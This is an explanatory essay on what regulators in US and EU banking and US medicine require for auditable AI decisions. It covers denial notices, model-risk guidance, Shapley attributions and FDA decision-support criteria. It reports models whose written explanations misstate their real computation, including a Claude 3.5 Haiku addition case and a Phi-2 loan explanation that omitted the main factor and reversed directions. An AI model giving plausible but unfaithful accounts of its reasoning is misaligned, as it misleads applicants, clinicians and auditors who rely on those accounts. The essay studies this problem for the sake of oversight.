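# Auditable AI outputs in law, medicine and finance, and the case for showing intermediate steps

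## What an auditable AI output is, and why regulated work demands one

An auditable AI output is one that a competent outsider can later trace to its inputs, check step by step and attribute to a responsible person. Banks, hospitals and law firms use AI systems to produce decisions, recommendations and written analysis, and the supervisors, health regulators and courts that oversee this work want to be able to check the outputs afterwards. Their rules differ on what an explanation must contain. Many require reasons, or a basis that someone can review, but not every step.

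In an invented example, a lender's system declines a personal loan application with the line "Declined: repayments too high for income". The applicant earns £2,500 a month and already pays £850 a month on other debts. The new loan would add £300, bringing the total to £1,150, or 46% of income. The lender's ceiling is 40%. Anyone checking the refusal needs the payslip and credit file behind those figures, the calculation, and the ceiling that applied on the day of the decision.

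A hospital AI system reads a 67-year-old man's blood results and suggests iron-deficiency anaemia. To check this, a doctor needs the haemoglobin and ferritin values (ferritin reflects the body's iron stores), evidence that they are recent and belong to this patient, the thresholds the system applied, and its reasons for setting other causes aside.

In the last output, a memo for an English law firm, the conclusion is that a claim over an unpaid invoice is out of time. Payment was due on 4 March 2020, the claimant went to court on 20 March 2026, and the limit for an ordinary contract claim is six years. A lawyer can confirm the dates and the rule in minutes, but an omission is harder to spot. If the debtor acknowledged the debt in a signed letter in 2021, the six years restart from that letter, and the conclusion is wrong even though the dates and the rule are right.

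An intermediate step is any finding, rule, calculation or inference between the input and the conclusion in these cases. A step is load-bearing if changing it would change the conclusion. The £850 of existing repayments is load-bearing. If £200 of it belongs to someone else with the same name, the total falls to £950, or 38% of income, and the application passes. A £20 error in the same figure would not change the result.

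Checking only an AI's final answer can miss flaws in its reasoning. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, illustrates this with two models that calculate a patient's risk score. Both arrive at 2 and correctly recommend anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment), but one uses flawed reasoning. The illustration doesn't show how often this happens, but a hospital would care because the same flaw may produce a wrong score for the next patient.

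### What a model writes and what it computes

A fixed formula could have produced the loan refusal, while the memo, and quite possibly the diagnosis, would come from a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers in text. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root, 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. Anyone who remembers the theorem can check each step.

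A reader who checks the steps still cannot confirm that the model reached 30 this way. The steps on the page are the model's stated reasoning, which can differ from its mechanism, the computation inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to add 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the internal computation found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one, which is a valid way to add but leaves out the lookup.

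An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart. Their example was a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in that situation. They also argued, awkwardly for auditors, that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and wanted researchers to measure how faithful each one is.

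*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses this distinction and adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps its user do something, such as decide more accurately. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards body NIST, separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a lender can be right to refuse an applicant but misdescribe why it did so, or it can wrongly refuse an applicant and accurately describe how it reached that decision.

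In practice people blur these distinctions. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 research papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. It classified 217 as resting their central claims on the assumption that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation. That group included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to say much about either field.

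In some cases, this matters less than it first appears to someone checking an output. Zohny's medical ethics post *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* considers the problem in AMIE, a Google system that plans patients' care and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Zohny likens a model's mechanism to the workings of a doctor's brain, and its stated reasoning to what the doctor says when asked. Doctors also work partly by intuition and supply reasons afterwards, and nobody examines their brains to check those reasons. Since AMIE's visible deliberation may also be constructed afterwards, Zohny suggests that its citations may deserve more weight, because a clinician can look them up. The loan calculation can also be checked directly, since £1,150 is 46% of £2,500 however the model reached that figure.

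The diagnosis is harder to audit. Suppose the referral letter already contained the words "probably iron deficiency", and the model followed them and then wrote three sensible sentences about ferritin. Each sentence may be true, but the doctor would wrongly believe that a second opinion had confirmed the first. When a conclusion rests on judgement, correct steps do not show what produced it, and finding out requires testing the model as well as reading the steps carefully.

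### Checking one output and auditing the system

Auditors of a whole system check whether the lender built, tested and approved its model properly, and how the model treats applicants as a group. Someone reviewing a single output checks whether the lender was right to refuse that applicant. Neither check replaces the other, because a well-run system can misread a payslip, and a refusal that looks faultless on its own may belong to a pattern of refusing one group too often, which shows only across many files.

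The word "explanation" is used in the same two ways. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) observes that one can explain how an AI system makes decisions in general, as a recipe explains how to bake a cake without mentioning any particular cake. But people who ask for an explanation of a decision usually want the reasons for that outcome. The paper holds that such an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. Answering the second question helps identify the steps the decision depended on. None of the three requires a full account of how the model works internally.

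The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes this distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system, while an outcome-based explanation says in plain language what happened in a particular decision. For the loan, a process-based explanation would cover how the lender tested the model and who approved the 40% ceiling, and an outcome-based one would give the applicant the 46% and the figures behind it. The ICO applies the distinction to several kinds of content. For instance, an explanation of data covers both where the training data came from and which facts about this applicant the system used. An explanation of responsibility is almost entirely process-based, though it should also tell the applicant whom to ask for a human review.

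These terms come from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which has been under review since the UK changed its data law in June 2025. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The details may therefore change, but the distinction is not unique to the UK, since Phillips and colleagues use the same two terms.

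Checking one output often requires process records as well. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for that customer's income. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs information that the conversation doesn't contain: which version of the model was running, what standing instructions and settings it had, who approved its release, and whether anyone had patched it in a hurry.

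For the same reason, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, doubt that explaining models is the right place to start. They borrow from English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies and treat a decision as a process that begins well before the moment of deciding and includes its effects. They argue that many faults arise outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people who set it up. They want records that let a reviewer examine both the single decision and the process around it. They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because a reader can lose the relevant fact in a mass of others. The same objection applies to the view that showing more steps always makes an output easier to audit.

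Engineers tend to define auditability more narrowly. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to trace what each step in a workflow "saw and did". *Auditable by Construction* (2026), on AI analysis in company finance departments, requires that every claim be traceable to its sources and that a human controller be able to review it. The finance definition is closer to what a regulator needs because it requires evidence from outside the system and a person to weigh it.

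### Why the demand arises

The clearest reason regulated work demands auditable outputs is that mistakes harm someone other than the person who makes them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an explanation, but owes nobody one for losing their own. They add that there must also be some reason to suspect a mistake and some value in knowing whether one was made, such as compensation or a correction. Explanations take time, so a doctor who justified every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer errors but would see fewer patients. They point out that this is why new medical graduates have to explain their decisions, while the requirement is relaxed for experienced doctors.

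The condition about suspicion creates a practical difficulty because suspicion usually comes late. In the mortgage case, the complaint arrives months after the chatbot went live. In a companion case that Ojewale and colleagues imagine, a health system uses an AI tool to draft visit notes, and several months pass before its safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up. By then, Ojewale and colleagues write, the evidence in many organisations is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. An organisation therefore has to keep the record from the first day, even though it may owe an explanation only once somebody has grounds to complain.

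Someone also has to answer for the decision. In both of these scenarios, people keep the formal authority, with loan officers deciding on lending and clinicians verifying the notes and placing the orders. A doctor who signs a machine-drafted note vouches for it, and cannot honestly do so without some way to examine it. In the ICO's view, handing more of the work to software does not reduce this responsibility. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the regulator's Richard Nevinson on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Nevinson was speaking of organisations' duties under data protection law, which are separate from the duties doctors and lawyers have under professional rules.

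The person affected may want to contest the decision. UK data protection law gives people safeguards when an organisation makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists these safeguards as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the ICO describes the recent reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". That right is hard to use for an applicant who is told only "repayments too high for income". An applicant who sees the £850 can notice that part of the debt is not theirs.

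### Three readers

That applicant is one of three readers with different needs, along with the professional who relies on the output and the supervisor, auditor or court that checks it afterwards. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts someone checking compliance, who asks whether the system conforms to equality law, with the person affected, who is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair and how to get a better result next time. A few figures and a contact for review may be enough to answer the loan applicant.

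The professional reads the output before acting on it, often in a hurry, and is trained to judge its substance. The doctor with the blood results wants to see the values and the alternatives the system rejected, and has little use for the model's version number. The lawyer wants to see the dates, the rule, and whether and where the system looked for an acknowledgement of the debt.

A supervisor or court may review the file months or years later, sometimes without access to the people involved. They need the version number, the approvals and the ceiling that applied at the time, and a supervisor may also want to compare this refusal with several hundred others. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the form and detail of an account depend on who is entitled to it. Phillips and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between a detailed explanation, which may be accurate but useless to some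 readers, and a short one, which is easy to grasp but leaves much out. A lender can handle this by keeping one full record and drawing a different account from it for each reader. The applicant's letter can then be four lines long, provided it gives the figures the refusal was based on.

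## What explanation is owed in credit and banking

In the United States, a lender's refusal letter can give its reasons in a few words and without any figures. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to reasons, and Regulation B sets out what those reasons must contain. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the reasoning behind the Act's 1976 amendments. Lawmakers thought people gained little from hearing that they had missed a lender's standards, and more from learning that they had not lived in the area long enough, had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt.

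### What a refused applicant must receive in the US

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must normally be in writing. It must name the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, and include a set paragraph about the ban on discrimination. The lender must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can get them by asking within 60 days. Businesses with revenues above $1 million in the previous year get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

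A lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons, and they must be specific. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Either statement may be true, but the applicant cannot tell from it what to correct.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. In the invented loan refusal, "repayments too high for income" would therefore probably be specific enough for a US notice, and the lender could leave out the 46%, the 40% ceiling and the £850 of existing repayments.

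The commentary is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender can cite only factors the system scored and must include every principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. In the terms used earlier, Regulation B requires a short explanation that is faithful, not merely plausible.

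Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement, so they have to know at which stage an application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons given to the applicant must come from the score. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer turned them down, the reasons must be the officer's. If the score fell in a grey band and the officer refused after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. A lender that stores only the final decision cannot write any of these notices reliably.

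Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose when it relied on outside information, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must also list the main factors that lowered that score. The commentary warns that neither disclosure replaces the specific reasons for the refusal. But for an applicant whose file contains £200 a month of somebody else's debt, the mention of the credit report may be the more useful part of the letter because it shows where to look for the mistake. The protection depends on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that borrowers refused over their rental history have different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

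### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B is older than the models that many lenders now use, and some of those models are so complicated that lenders can't easily say why they rejected an applicant. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that these lenders must still give specific reasons and cannot use the complexity of their models as an excuse.

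A year later the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders who tick reasons on the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons and leaves a space for others. The circular said that ticking the nearest reason does not satisfy the law if the real one is not on the list. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably fail, even if the lender treats the profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

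The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau gave general reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and guidance was generally not binding. It did not single out either circular as a misreading of the law, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

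The circulars took their main points from ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary, all of which remain in effect. The commentary contains both the rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors used and the rule about surprising factors such as the age of a car. Lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's view on particular cases. A lender that writes "purchasing history" no longer contradicts any current CFPB guidance, but it still has to persuade a court or another regulator that the phrase is specific. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for consumer lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in litigation. State attorneys general and the banking regulators can also enforce the rules, so lenders still face risk.

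The bureau has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns denial notices. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others. Faithful reasons may matter more now because an applicant who suspects discrimination has fewer other ways to argue it. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reported. A notice that names the rental record at least gives the applicant or a lawyer a specific factor to investigate.

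### Colorado adds the part that software played

Federal law does not require a denial notice to mention that software was involved, but Colorado will from 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The governor signed the bill in May, replacing the state's 2024 AI law before its main duties took effect. When the bill passed, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

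The law covers automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, including decisions on lending, insurance, health care and jobs. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law would cover a language model that recommends refusing a loan, even if an officer signs the letter, but normally not one that only summarises the loan file for the officer.

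Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the lender must describe, in plain language, the decision and the role the technology played in it. It must also offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data the system used. The applicant can ask the lender to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

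Under the statute, the human reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the system's limitations, the categories of its inputs and the principal factors behind the output, but not its source code or internal parameters.

A lender does not have to send a separate Colorado notice if its federal denial notice also meets the state's requirements. A notice with only what Regulation B requires would not meet them, because it leaves out the technology's role and the applicant's rights under state law. Adding a few sentences may be enough. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), notes that some entities are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal duties, so a bank must first determine whether it is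 exempt. Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties.

Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules to go with the statute. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules extend to automated decisions about existing accounts and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

### What Europe requires

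EU law requires the lender to explain how the system used the applicant's data, which Regulation B lets it leave out. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what that phrase required.

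In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to produce the credit profile, concisely and in a form the customer could understand. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It suggested that telling customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might be enough.

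This ruling is the clearest legal authority against the idea that a proper explanation must expose every intermediate step. The Court treated full disclosure as a failure to perform the duty to explain, because an ordinary customer could not use it. But the word "actually" means that a lender cannot meet the standard by describing a method it did not use, however clear the description.

For the invented loan, a US notice could give only "repayments too high for income" as the reason. An explanation in the spirit of the Austrian ruling would add that the lender compares total monthly repayments with income, that the applicant's repayments came to 46% of income, and that the application would have passed at 40% or below. This explanation fits in two sentences and covers every step the decision depended on.

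The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest against the customer's to decide how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny customers access to such information.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made by automated means, though in an earlier case the Court held that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including checking individuals' creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of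 the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 could lead to vague explanations. A bank might write that its system produced a risk score, that an officer considered the score, and that the main element was the applicant's financial position. This could all be true, and the applicant would still not know what to correct. The Austrian ruling is a better model because it requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, but it interprets the GDPR, and courts have not settled how much of it applies to the AI Act.

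The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to as late as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but the chapter the Commission proposed to postpone also includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender should therefore check the consolidated text before assuming that a delay to the high-risk requirements also delays the right to an explanation.

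### What a bank owes its supervisor

Bank supervisors look at whether a model works, which these rules on applicants do not show. They call their concern model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it.

For fifteen years the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It asked banks to document their models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. It also expected banks to review each model at least once a year. Such documentation comes close to meeting the definition of an auditable output, but it describes the model as a whole and provides little information about any single applicant.

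On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps much of the structure. Banks should still examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with outcomes, and monitor it in use. They should also still arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

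The expectations are looser, though. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and its use. It says adequate documentation helps a bank manage model risk and keep operating when circumstances change, but it omits the older test of whether an unfamiliar reader could understand the model.

The guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk.

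Another footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. A chatbot that advises on mortgages would therefore not be covered. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so the invented 40% ceiling, which is one division and one comparison, would probably not count. A statistical scorecard or a machine-learning model that predicts defaults would count. For anything outside the guidance, the bank's own governance should determine the controls.

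The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also rescinded a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit scoring models. It said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Unnamed sources told The Daily Record (2026) in June that AI already comes up in every bank examination, with regulators trying to learn how banks use it and not yet prescribing what they should do. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state banking regulators have given banks a clearer idea of how examiners may assess AI, including the generative systems that the federal guidance omits.

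### Turning a scorecard into reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard has to put an applicant's points into words. It uses reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that counted against the applicant. In an invented example, a scorecard has four factors and a maximum of 250 points, and an applicant who needs 180 to pass gets 160. The obvious way to choose the reasons is to see where the applicant lost the most points against the maximum. This applicant lost 45 on payment history, 30 on debt compared with income, 10 on length of credit history and 5 on time in the current job.

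The CFPB's commentary describes two other ways to rank the factors. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The last two columns of this table use invented averages to show the difference. A minus sign means the applicant scored above the average.

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant's score | Points below maximum | Points below average of those who just passed | Points below average of all applicants |
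|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 100 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 17 |
| Debt compared with income | 80 | 50 | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 30 | 10 | −4 | −2 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 25 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
| Total | 250 | 160 | 90 | 22 | 26 |

When this applicant is compared with people who just passed, only debt and payment history look like reasons for the refusal, and debt comes first. A comparison with the maximum scores would make the other two factors, length of credit history and time in the job, look like reasons too, but it would be odd to give either because the applicant has more of both than the typical person who just passed. Full marks on both would raise the total by only 15 points, to 175, which still fails, while 20 more points on either debt or payment history would be enough to pass.

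The commentary accepts other methods only if they produce substantially similar results. A lender that measures against the maximum would therefore have to check its rankings against one of the two averages, and on these figures it would have trouble defending a list of four reasons. The safer notice gives only two, "debt compared with income" and "payment history".

The two averages also produce slightly different orders. Compared with the average for all applicants, payment history comes first by a single point. Both orders are acceptable because the commentary allows either method. So even with four factors and simple addition, "the main reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with. An auditor needs the chosen averages, the pass mark and the applicant's points to check the notice, though the notice can lawfully omit all of them.

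### What changes with a complex model

A scorecard adds up points, so each factor contributes the same amount whatever the other factors are. In a complex model, the factors interact. A large debt, for example, may matter little for someone who always pays on time but a great deal for someone who has missed payments. The lender then can't read each factor's contribution from a list of points and has to estimate it.

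The usual tool is the Shapley attribution, which comes from a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Suppose a model estimates a typical applicant's risk of default at 20%. Substituting a particular applicant's debts raises the estimate to 30%, substituting their missed payments instead raises it to 25%, and substituting both raises it to 55%, a rise of 35 points. If debt is added first, it contributes 10 points and missed payments contribute the other 25. If missed payments are added first, they contribute 5 points and debt contributes 30. The Shapley attribution averages the two orders, giving debt 20 points and missed payments 15, which together account for the whole rise.

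With more factors, the calculation averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The attribution of factor *i* among *n* factors is φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of factors that come before *i* in a given order, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the factors in S take the applicant's values. A model with 17 inputs has 131,072 such sets, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample.

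The "typical applicant" has the same effect on Shapley attributions as the averages have on the methods in the commentary. The attributions show why this person looks riskier than most if the lender builds the typical applicant from all past applicants, and why this person fell short if it uses people who just passed. The commentary doesn't mention Shapley attributions, so a lender would have to show that its version gives results similar to those of the approved methods.

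Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured how well such attributions hold up. They trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The combination was more accurate than a logistic regression, which adds weighted factors much as a scorecard does. On 6,517 test cases, the combination missed 364 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, while the logistic regression missed 473 and wrongly flagged 570. A standard random forest, a simpler machine-learning model, achieved most of that gain, missing 370 and wrongly flagging 44.

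The explanations were much less reliable than the predictions. Pratama and Tseng compared Shapley attributions with LIME, another common method, which fits a simple model around one applicant's case. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but only one of the top three, and the factor LIME ranked first came eleventh in the Shapley ranking. A lender that changed its explanation software could therefore give different reasons in its letters for the same decisions.

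Four reasons may also leave much of the decision unexplained. In the test cases, the four largest factors accounted for an average of 72% of the total attribution, and a typical case needed six to reach 80%. The commentary's advice could still be sound, since applicants may have no use for six reasons, but a short list leaves out more when the lender uses a model like this one.

The study also found that the combined model relied heavily on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected the applicant's credit history, and hardly at all on the separate record of earlier defaults, which ranked sixteenth of 17. A notice that accurately listed the model's main factors would therefore include the grade and omit the defaults behind it. Pratama and Tseng warn that such a notice may describe the model correctly and still mislead the applicant. It may also violate Regulation B, because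 citing a "loan grade" reveals little more than that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards. The lender would do better to identify what lowered the grade.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Attributions are lists of positive and negative numbers that few applicants or loan officers want to read. One popular solution is to have a language model turn the largest ones into a short explanation. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with Microsoft's Phi-2, a small model from 2023, and took the usual precautions. They gave it the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the four largest attributions with their signs, and asked for two or three sentences without jargon or numerals. They also set the model to produce the same text whenever it received the same prompt.

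The audited case was a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan, equal to a year's income, had by far the largest attribution, but the model's explanation never mentioned it. The explanation cited the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plans for the money as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, renting raised the predicted risk, but age, income and the venture each slightly lowered it. Age was also not among the four factors that the prompt had listed as the most important.

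This text would have failed as a denial notice on the points where Regulation B is strictest, because it left out the principal reason and named factors that had not counted against the applicant. Mentioning age could also have caused trouble, because ECOA restricts the use of age in lending and the lender would have appeared to admit to something its model had not done.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's general associations about credit overrode the figures in the prompt. That could explain the venture, since business loans are reputed to be risky. It explains the income less well, because a model that associated high income with safety should have got the direction right. Pratama and Tseng also found that income raised the risk for roughly half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest, so the language model had no general rule to apply.

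This was one case with one small, dated model, and the study does not estimate how often such errors occur. A current model might well copy four signs correctly, but the lender would still need to check. The study proposes three simple checks: whether every factor in the text was in the list, whether each has the right direction, and whether the largest one appears. These can run automatically before a letter goes out. If the text fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead.

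The template may be the better choice from the start. "Loan amount; home ownership status" would satisfy the commentary's request for factors without explanation, and it makes no claim about direction that could be backwards. A lender in Europe, which has to say more about how it used the data, can rerun the model with a smaller loan and add a sentence giving an amount that would have passed. Relying on supervisors to catch an error about direction would be unwise, because SR 26-2 covers the model that calculated the risk but not the language model that described it, although Regulation B applies to the letter whichever model was wrong.

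## What explanation is owed in medicine

In US medicine, the explanation goes to the clinician before the decision, whereas a lender explains a refusal to the applicant afterward. The explanation can also determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so developers can sell it without first satisfying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify for the exclusion, the software must, among other conditions, let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

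### The test for escaping device regulation

Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

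The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace. The second limits the software to medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. A single blood glucose result qualifies as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The third requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, so software that advises patients remains a device. The invented anaemia system could meet all three, since it reads haemoglobin and ferritin results already in the record and makes a suggestion to a doctor.

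The fourth criterion concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, including which clinicians and patients it is for. They should identify the inputs and explain how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm: the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A clinician can then judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own.

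All of this can go in the labelling because it is the same for every patient. The output should add the relevant facts about the individual patient and any gaps or problems in the data, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline or comparing them with a reference database. This is the closest the FDA comes in its guidance to asking for intermediate steps, though it does not ask for all of them. It warns developers against information overload and says they should put the facts that matter most to the decision first and make further detail available. As with credit models, complexity is no excuse for leaving out the basis for a recommendation, and neither is commercial secrecy.

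### The kidney-disease example

One of the guidance's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, or kidney failure. It applies clinical practice guidelines to the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic data in the patient's record. The labelling identifies the intended clinicians and patients. The decision is not urgent, and the clinicians have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The developer specifies the data the software needs and the quality required, describes how it built and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines. The guidelines contain enough information about the studies behind them. The output describes how each patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing.

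Suppose a guideline recommends considering a kidney transplant for patients who have no active cancer and whose hearts can withstand surgery. The software lists "transplant assessment" as an option for one patient and notes that the record contains no cancer diagnosis and that it found no heart scan. The kidney specialist knows that another hospital scanned the patient's heart last month and found serious disease, so she crosses the option off. Without the note about the scan, she might have assumed that the software had taken the result into account.

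Because this software follows written criteria, the list of matches is more or less its whole reasoning. A model trained on past cases may have no such list. In one example from the guidance, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The labelling covers the purpose, users and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. But the clinician cannot tell which information the software considered, whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the software as a device.

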